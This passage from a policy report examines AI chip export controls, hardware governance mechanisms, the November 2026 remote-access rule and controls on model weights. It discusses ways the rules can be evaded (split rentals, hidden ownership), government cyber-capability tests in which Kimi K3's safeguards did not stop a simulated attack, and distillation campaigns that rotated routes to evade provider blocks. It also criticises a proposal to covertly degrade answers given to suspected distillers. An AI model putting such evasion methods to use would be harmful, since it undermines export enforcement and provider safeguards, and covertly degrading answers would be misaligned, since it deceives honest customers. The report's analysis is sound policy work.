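A chip that meters its operations could also enforce an expiring licence. It would arrive with an allowance of operations and stop when that ran out, until the owner loaded a new licence digitally signed by the regulator or manufacturer. The owner could enter the licence by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so an allowance for 90 days of continuous use would be about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold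 in Belfield's proposal, would use up the allowances of about 13,000 chips. A smuggled chip running at full speed would stop within three months unless its new owner could get another licence or bypass the restriction.

Another idea is to limit which chips can work together. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, whereas a small group can run a finished model. A manufacturer could let each chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed set of other chips, perhaps the few hundred in the same delivery. Buyers could then run models for customers but would struggle to combine many small purchases into a training cluster.

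This would be more selective than the 2022 limit on link speed. But DeepSeek trained its models on chips with slowed links, and researchers keep finding training methods that need less communication, so such a limit would probably become somewhat less effective over time.

### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 such mechanisms, grouped by whether they monitor what chips do, verify what their owners claim, or enforce limits. It rates each as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering work but no basic research), requiring research and development (plausible but with no working prototype), or speculative.

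The monitoring tools he considers ready need no new chips. Cloud companies already record which chips each customer uses and for how long. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster but can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. In cooperative data centres, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

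Reliable metering inside the chip is further away. Ansari compares three designs:

- The manufacturer could reuse the existing counters. This is the cheapest option and the weakest, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware can reach them.
- It could scatter thousands of tiny locks across the chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. An attacker would have to defeat a great many locks, but each is physically exposed.
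- It could seal the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that watches everything going in and out. One enclosure is easier to protect, but everything depends on it, and nobody has measured how much it would slow the chip.

The last two need new hardware. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If that is right, the United States and China could not rely on such meters to police a treaty before about 2032. He worries that chipmaking may be less concentrated by then, which would leave some of the world's chips without the feature. The timetable assumes that people do the engineering, but AI now does a good deal of it, so design might go much faster than he expects. Factories and the replacement of old chips would still take years.

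He also argues for a lower standard of security. A chip does not have to resist every attack by a government laboratory if an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find. IAEA seals work this way, since they are easy to cut but inspectors can tell when one has been cut. However, inspectors must be able to examine the chip, and a smuggler won't let them.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee passed a version of it in March 2026. Under that version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year after the Act became law to require that advanced chips sent abroad have a "chip security mechanism" that can verify whether someone has diverted them.

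The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. The Commerce Department could therefore comply without requiring any chip to report its location. Companies would have to tell BIS when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when they found signs of tampering.

The original bill gave the department 180 days for the first requirement. The March version also allowed two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them if the department chose to, so that requirement could come as late as four years after the Act. Rehman, who has no legal background, makes a sound practical objection to the audits. "Periodic" visits need not be random, and an owner who knows the date can borrow back the missing chips.

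The Act is in the defence bill that Congress is on track to pass, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report. Negotiators may have changed the March deadlines.

Industry has been divided over whether the checks can work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced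 chips to have a licence to operate.

Some supporters have money at stake too. Three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, wrote to congressional leaders in favour of the Act and acknowledged that they would benefit. They argued that better verification would speed up export approvals and so increase chip sales. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported on the letter, citing NBC, in *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

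### Nvidia's own software

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would make neoclouds outside the United States use its Fleet Intelligence software, although the law does not yet require this. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and it covers more than 100,000 chips.

*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and open-source and also monitors the chips' health. The tool appears to use response times in its location check. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions "communications latency", although Nvidia's announcement does not. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia has not given a start date, listed the chips or said what happens to a company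 that refuses.

The requirement also does not cover American companies and buyers that are not neoclouds, and several of the smuggling cases involved front companies in the United States. Smugglers have no reason to install the software, but it is useful because it makes honest customers easy to recognise, so BIS can focus its visits on the others.

### Objections and replies

Buyers worry about what the chips will reveal. The seller learns little beyond what is in the sales contract from a check that confirms a data centre's location to within 20 miles. Metering is more intrusive, because a competitor could learn a lot from the size and timing of a company's training runs. Most people whom CSIS interviewed wanted the data to go to the manufacturer, which would tell the government only about anomalies. One official wondered how an enforcement agent was supposed to know "what all these 1s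 and 0s mean", so this arrangement would also suit officials.

A more serious concern among security engineers is that anyone who steals a regulator's signing key could also switch off a chip, which may be running a hospital's computers. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption device with built-in government access that the Clinton administration promoted in 1993. In 1994 a researcher, Matt Blaze, showed that users could defeat the government's access and keep the encryption.

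This argument is strong against remote shutdown and expiring licences but weak against location checks. If a chip only responds to timing requests, someone else who has the key cannot use it to shut the chip down. At worst, the check gives a false location, which leaves BIS no better informed than it is today. Regulators could reasonably start with location checks and add locks only after outside experts have spent a few years trying to break them.

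Foreign buyers may also prefer chips without a built-in American control. People CSIS interviewed thought customers would accept one only if they could not get a licence without it and could not buy an equivalent product elsewhere. AI chips come close to meeting both conditions outside China, because Huawei has few to spare. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval, though he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

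China's government, by contrast, distrusts such controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain supposed back doors in the H20 chip, after American politicians had called for chip tracking. A year later Beijing denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This distrust could cost Nvidia sales of the H200 and other chips that it may legally sell in China. It would not reduce legal sales of the newer chips, which are already barred from China.

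Chips already sold are the hardest to control. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says that only its Blackwell and later chips support the signed reports that Fleet Intelligence relies on. That excludes the H100s and H200s in data centres today, and anyone holding a smuggled chip can decline an update that would add a check. Supporters of the Act can reply that old chips soon become a small part of the total. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, the chips in use when a rule begins will provide at most a quarter of it two years later. That helps control the training of the largest models, but an unchecked H100 can still run a finished model for as long as the chip works.

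## Control of computing power used remotely

A chip in the Malaysian state of Johor can pass every location check while it trains a model for a company in Beijing. The company sends its code and data over the internet and gets back the trained weights. Until November 2026, this was generally legal, even for a company that could not have bought the same chip anywhere without a US licence.

### Why renting was legal

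The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover commodities, software and technology. In an advisory opinion, a formal reply to a company's questions, BIS (2009) concluded that a firm selling computing capacity provides a service, because it doesn't ship or transmit any of these things to the customer. The service itself was therefore outside the EAR, and the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

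Under the opinion, sending controlled software or unpublished manuals to the customer would still be an export. A US provider also needed a licence for computing that it knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. But the company had told BIS that cloud providers can't see what their customers run, so few of them would have that knowledge.

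BIS already had one control on remote use. Exporters could ship certain computers without a licence as long as no nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan or Syria used them, even over a network. The 2009 opinion dropped this condition for clouds in which work moves among many machines and nobody can tell which one a given person is using. That reasoning fits large AI projects badly, because a company that trains a big model usually rents an identified block of chips for months, and the provider knows which machines it is using.

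BIS extended the argument in two later opinions. In 2011 it decided that a cloud company does not make a deemed export when its foreign technicians can see controlled data that customers have stored. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) objected that the opinions so far covered few situations and left the burden of compliance on the user. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS found that no software is exported when a foreigner uses a program on an American server without downloading it. BIS applied this even to foreign government users of some restricted encryption software. DeButts (2014) wrote that the 2014 opinion "completes the picture" of how providers could legally serve customers abroad.

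A Chinese laboratory that wanted 1,000 H100s in 2025 needed a licence to import them into China. Under the headquarters test, it also needed one to install them at its own Malaysian subsidiary. If a Malaysian-owned company bought the chips and rented them to the laboratory, usually nobody needed a licence unless someone knew that the work would support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

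### Attempts to control the customer

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to record each customer's name, address, means of payment and ultimate owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

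The proposed rule's identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, and its reports on AI training came from one that President Biden signed in 2023. The Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. The proposal would have given the government information but would not have required licences. It would have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips only if that company was reselling an American provider's service.

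Congress has tried to give BIS more direct power over remote use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the basis for BIS's rules, covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers but does not mention remote use. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence when certain foreign users access a controlled item over a network. The House passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed in the Senate. The House passed another in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate. The defence bill now before Congress contains a similar requirement and may become law first.

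The administration acted before Congress did. In August 2026, Wang (2026) reported in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* that controls could soon extend to remote use and give data centres in South-East Asia more compliance work. The Commerce Department issued the rule in November. Johnson (2026) notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the department used its powers under the 2018 Act to skip the usual advance notice and comment.

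The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS still has to explain the rule to exporters and decide on the licences.

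### How section 744.24 works

The data-centre provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers the AI chips on the control list, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory sold separately.

Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers these items needs a licence if they have "knowledge", in the EAR's broad sense, that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to certain customers. The duty applies at each sale, so a server maker can't rely on Nvidia having already checked the buyer.

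The customers in question are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS includes direct and indirect access, so a licence is still needed when a Chinese company uses a data centre through a reseller. Officials will consider applications case by case, which is more lenient than a presumption of refusal.

Computing power is "significant" when it exceeds 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the TPP of all the chips added together. The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones. Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

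A licence requirement can also arise after delivery. For example, a hypothetical Japanese cloud company with 2,000 H100s in Osaka rents 500 to a Chinese games company for a chatbot and the rest to Japanese banks. The games company's share is 500 × 15,832, or 7.9 million TPP, so the cloud company needs no licence under this section. Six months later, the games company asks for 300 more chips. These would raise its total to 12.7 million TPP, so the cloud company would need a licence before providing them, even though no chip would move or change owner. It would still need one if the 300 chips were in Tokyo and it ran the two sites as one system.

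Data centres that already provided this much computing power to such customers must obtain a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, 2026, if they want to continue. Applying by that date is not enough, so a slow review could force an operator to either stop serving its customer or risk its standing with BIS.

The section exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos or products an app shows each person. BIS says these do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption is valuable to Chinese social media companies and online shops, which have millions of foreign users. But the same chips can train a language model, so the data centre's operator has to know what its customer is running. The operator would find it hard to tell from monitoring software whether the customer is training a recommender or a chatbot, because both are AI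 models.

### The threshold in chips

At 15,832 TPP each, 757 H100s stay just under the limit and the 758th exceeds it. Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips that fit under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | about 570 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | about 330 |
| Nvidia Rubin, the generation after Blackwell | about 140,000, from the speeds Nvidia announced in January 2026 | about 85 |

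Nvidia sells B200-class chips in racks of 72, so five racks exceed the limit. With Rubin, two do.

The largest training clusters have more than 100,000 chips and have outgrown single data centres (Shilov 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). A cluster of 100,000 B200s has 3.6 billion TPP, 300 times the limit. A developer using 757 H100s at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed would need more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Belfield's treaty proposal.

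A good model can be trained with far less than that. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which match the H100 in TPP. That is 2.7 times the new limit of 757 chips. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for the whole run, which would take roughly five months instead of two at the limit. The threshold would therefore slow a repeat of V3 without preventing it, although a 2024 model is now well behind the frontier.

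The limit also applies to running models. Serving one user takes less computing power than training a model, but the total grows with the number of users, so a Chinese company whose chatbot becomes popular in Indonesia could exceed the limit without training anything.

Because the limit is fixed, it will apply to more ordinary buyers as chips improve, just as the computer limits of the 1990s did. A hospital supplier with a Chinese parent company might exceed it in 2029 with one cabinet of ordinary servers.

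### A licence for the chips

The rule requires a licence for the chips rather than treating the computing itself as an export. It relies on the fact that a change of end use within a foreign country already counts as an in-country transfer. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud services but does not, on its face, overturn it.

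BIS probably chose this form because its authority over transfers of goods is secure, while its authority over services abroad is doubtful until Congress acts. As a result, the duties fall on whoever supplies or holds the chips, and BIS may be unable to act against a Chinese customer that lies about its ownership.

The chips must also be abroad for the section to apply. A sale from Nvidia to a cloud company in Virginia is not an export, and neither is a change in that company's customers. The section therefore does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, even though the rule is meant to keep American computing power from Chinese developers. American cloud companies may still refuse such business for other reasons. The 2024 proposal would have covered these companies, and a law on remote access could cover them too.

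BIS's power over existing services is weaker for the same reason. The chips are already in place, and the operator may have changed nothing since they arrived. Under the rule, an operator without a licence after the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that buys new chips every year, but much less so for one that plans to run its H100s until they wear out.

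### What customers could still do

A laboratory could split its work among providers. If it rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected companies, it would have 7,000 chips, about nine times the limit, but no single provider would exceed the limit. Training one large model across ten companies' sites would be slow and difficult. But a laboratory also has to run experiments and answer users, and it can do much of that on separate blocks of 700 chips.

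Splitting up a training run may get easier too. Shilov reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing networks that join data centres in different regions into one system. If a customer used similar methods to connect clusters at two competing companies, the clusters might count as "linked", but neither company would necessarily know. A confidential register of large Chinese customers, like the opioid distributors' clearing house, would help. Section 744.24 alone cannot work as one, because no provider needs a licence below the limit.

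Using data centres built on foreign chips is only a limited way around the controls. The foreign direct product rule already covers almost all of these chips, and BIS claims that it covers Huawei's Ascend 910 series. BIS could hardly stop Huawei from equipping a data centre in a country friendly to China, but each processor sent there would be one fewer for developers in China, who are already short of them.

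Hidden ownership is probably the easiest way around the rule. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate. A supplier that checked only the building's owner would have found a well-known local business. To find Alibaba, it would have had to ask who operated the machines and for whom.

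BIS requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership or control, but a supplier in California has few ways to verify who owns a chain of private companies in several countries. Payments may be better evidence than company registers. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, and a small company with no obvious revenue must get that money from someone else. The data-centre operator can ask where the money comes from and, if it came as a large advance payment from another company, who owns that company.

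### The likely effect on Chinese laboratories

BIS expects the rule to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. Jefferies' forecast of Nvidia's lost sales gives a rough idea of how much computing power is involved. The low end of that forecast, $44 billion, would buy about 880,000 Blackwell chips, assuming a price of $50,000 per chip including its share of the server and network. Those chips would have roughly four times the computing power of all the 910C processors that Huawei planned to make in 2026.

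Chinese laboratories could quickly replace only part of the lost computing power. If Beijing released all of the roughly 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, they would provide about 30% as much computing power as the missing Blackwells. Beijing has held those chips back to protect its own chipmakers, but it has less reason to do so if its AI companies can no longer rent computing power abroad. Some companies will also get licences, divide their work among small providers or buy smuggled chips.

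The rule's effect may not be visible for a while. Existing services can continue at least until February, and laboratories will have trained many of the models they release in spring 2027 on chips they rented earlier. A laboratory that runs short of computing power will probably cut back on experiments and serving customers before it gives up its largest training run. This is the best test so far of whether computing power limits Chinese developers. If their models are still only about seven months behind at the end of 2027, either developers have got around the rule on a large scale or computing power matters less than the rule's supporters believe.

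### Reactions in Malaysia and in the industry

Malaysia has a lot to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts investment in data centres and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit, roughly $30 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. He reports that projects relying on demand from Chinese AI companies are now at risk. Developers of half-built data centres can look for other tenants, but those tenants may not want the same site or pay as much.

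On November 18, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should comply with the rule, but he asked Washington to explain the licensing requirements and how they apply to operators that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The second point matters to companies that provide only a building, power and cooling, because they may never learn what a tenant's customers do. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it officially received the requirements. A day later, The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for clearer guidance and support for companies.

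By December 1 the minister had sharpened his tone, telling parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rules because it had no proper records of who bought the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia asked the United States for the importers' names, a reasonable request because Nvidia's sales records and BIS's licence files would show Malaysian inspectors where to start. BIS may hesitate to share names during criminal investigations, but it will get little help from local officials who don't know which buildings to visit.

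Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be major issues. It advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese-owned customers from the rest. That would make compliance easier to prove, but it would lose some of the efficiency a cloud gains by letting any customer use whichever chips are free.

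### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The rule has also started a dispute about earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster says that BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about their legal status. Operators signed the access contracts believing that the rules allowed them, and some are worth billions of dollars.

The operators can point to BIS's own opinions, including one from 2009 that put computing services outside the EAR. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says US export controls did not prevent foreign data centres from providing remote access before November. If the old rules had required a licence, BIS would have had much less need for a new section.

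BIS describes the licence requirement already in force as covering chips exported "for" companies with Chinese headquarters. Suppose a supplier knew that a Malaysian company was buying an entire cluster for one Chinese customer, which had paid in advance and would use it for most of the chips' working life. On that reading, BIS could argue that the customer was the real end user and that the Malaysian company did little more than look after the chips. The argument would be much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider with hundreds of customers.

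The 2009 opinion also gives providers less protection than it seems to. It concerned a provider that could not see what its customers ran, and BIS warned that any departure from the facts described could change a company's obligations. An operator that built a cluster to one customer's specification knows much more about its customer, so its obligations could differ.

This uncertainty makes the February deadline awkward, because an operator seeking a licence for an existing service has to tell BIS whom it has been serving. That disclosure may give investigators evidence for a case about the years before the rule.

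## Model weights and other things that can be copied

A customer who rents chips to train a model ends up with a file of numbers called weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in under 40 minutes.

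An inspector who counts 9,500 chips where the records show 10,000 knows that 500 are missing. When someone copies a model's weights, the original file is still there, so counting files would not reveal the copying. Getting the copy back wouldn't help much, because whoever held it may have made others.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States faced the same problem with encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them. Until 1996 the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only versions with 40-bit keys, while American customers could get 128-bit versions from the same companies. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days, mostly using spare time on ordinary workstations.

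Strong encryption spread abroad despite the export rules. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program called PGP, which soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so his supporters published the program's source code on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages of a later version and rebuilt the software.

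The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in May 1999 an appeals panel ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The panel found that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion and was a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeals court held that source code is protected speech, without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

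The new rules of January 2000 let companies sell consumer encryption software with keys of any length to almost any buyer outside the embargoed countries, after a single technical review. Anyone could post source code online after telling the government where it would be. The lawsuits contributed to these changes, but American software firms had also complained for years about losing sales to foreign competitors.

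People who looked for strong encryption could always get it despite the export controls. But many ordinary users abroad had weak encryption for years because most people use whatever comes with their browser. The controls also left a security hole. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could make many browsers and websites use the old export-grade keys because some software still accepted them.

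### Files for printing guns

In 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, posted files that let a 3D printer make a plastic pistol. The State Department told him that he might have exported arms data without permission, since foreigners could download the files. He took them down within days, but by then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times and reposted them on other sites, according to *3D-Printed Firearms, Do-It-Yourself Guns, & the Second Amendment* (Jacobs and Haberman, 2017). Wilson could still legally give the files to people in the United States by email or on a flash drive, and any recipient could have passed them on to someone abroad.

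Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, sued in 2015, arguing that the rule violated its rights to free speech and to bear arms. The judge refused to suspend the rule. He found that Americans could still get guns and the files at home, and that the government had an important interest in keeping weapons from foreigners who might harm national security. An appeals court upheld the refusal in 2016 without deciding the speech question. It reasoned that any files posted during the lawsuit would stay online even if the government won.

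In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let Wilson publish. Several states sued and blocked the settlement. In 2020 the government moved most gun exports to the Commerce Department's rules, which still require a licence to post ready-to-print gun files. That requirement took effect in 2021 after another appeal, but the pistol files have been online throughout.

### What the cases mean for weights

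Neither lawsuit produced a final ruling on whether the government may stop someone from publishing dangerous code. The 1999 opinion in Bernstein's case protected only source code, because programmers read and discuss it, and left open whether code that only machines can read is also protected. Weights look more like machine-readable code, since nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers and say what they mean. But scientists publish weights so that others can study them, and a judge might consider that a form of expression.

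Courts can also accept that code is speech and still restrict it. In 2001 an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. A government that wanted to ban the publication of a particular model would probably make the same argument. It would have an easier case for a rule on private transfers, such as requiring a licence to send secret weights to a foreign customer, because that would restrict a sale without restricting publication.

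The exemption for published material in US export rules is partly a policy choice. BIS has already made exceptions to it for gun-printing files and some encryption software. BIS could try to add one for model weights, though it would surely be sued.

### The weights entry of January 2025

BIS first put model weights on the control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also sorted countries into tiers for chip sales. The new entry, 4E091, covered models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. At the time, few if any known models had used that much computing power. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that BIS used training operations as a proxy for performance and would probably raise the threshold later.

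Published weights were exempt from the export controls, and so were closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights. Refusing to export a model makes little sense when the buyer can download a better one. But the second exemption let Moonshot or any other developer shrink the list of controlled models by publishing the weights of a stronger model.

Sending controlled weights to any country required a licence. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could use an exception, even for their data centres in most other countries, if the site met security standards. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), BIS would by default refuse applications for buyers from anywhere else. The entry also applied to foreign weights trained on chips under US jurisdiction, including later fine-tuned versions. Gibson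 Dunn doubted that every foreign developer would learn of this claim or obey it.

BIS (2025) also stated that the rule did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". An American company would therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them for the whole world. Encryption exporters had faced a similar oddity, since they could ship a program as a book but not on a disk.

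BIS never enforced the rule and removed the entry in November 2026, so there is no record of how a weights licence would have worked. Earlier, in June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models in a different way, by issuing a directive to their developer, Anthropic.

### How far behind are the open models?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026, after Moonshot announced that it would publish the weights but before it did so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 well behind the best American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

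In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, with credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome is gaining the ability to run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this with about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 with none.

The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times.

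The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so one success shows only that the model can break into a small, badly protected company once someone gives it initial access. The testers had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers can't do. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so anyone can remove that model's safeguards.

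Several groups have tried to express the gap as a length of time by finding the earlier closed model that a new open one matches. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* did this in July, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) did the same in December for Kimi K3's successor. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared scores from 2024 to 2026.

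| Source | Open-weight model | Estimated lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open and closed models through most of 2025. It now thinks the gap has roughly held since July, but a constant gap still means open models keep getting better at hacking. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 represented the closed frontier in June, when the US government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models. Five months later, anyone could download a model that performed about as well on those tests.

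### Training on another model's answers

A developer that can't get a model's weights can still copy some of its abilities. In distillation, the developer sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Doing it with a competitor's model usually breaks the competitor's terms of use, but a control on weights doesn't apply, because the weights stay where they are.

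In September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. This is cheap, since a billion tokens would cost $25,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. The companies allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among their developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

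There is little public evidence for the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and some of it is confusing. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models.

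They also say that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic had released Fable 5 only about five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared and withdrawn it worldwide for part of that time. The claim is still plausible because developers often add this kind of data in the last stage of training. If it is true, a provider has only weeks to notice such a campaign before the results appear in a competitor's product.

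A developer that uses distillation still needs a good model of its own to start from and enough chips to train it. Kimi K3 failed to take full control of a machine in any of the 41 browser tests, which suggests that it didn't acquire everything the American models could do.

The agencies recommend that AI companies watch for suspicious patterns, such as a new account that immediately runs at maximum usage. They also want model providers, cloud companies and resellers to share what they find, because a campaign spread over several of them may look normal to each one. Their most questionable suggestion is that companies subtly alter a model's answers when they suspect distillation. An honest customer flagged by mistake could get worse code and never learn why.

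Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that a developer can buy conversations that other people have already had with a model. This is a harder problem because the provider sees only ordinary customers. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain its models.

### How laboratories guard weights

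A list of approved recipients can do little to control something that people can copy. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who had applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum.

Laboratories that want to keep weights secret start by encrypting the stored files, giving few employees access and requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions. Some chips can also keep a model's data encrypted in memory while the model runs. These measures protect against employees as well as outside hackers. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage after he copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres to his personal account.

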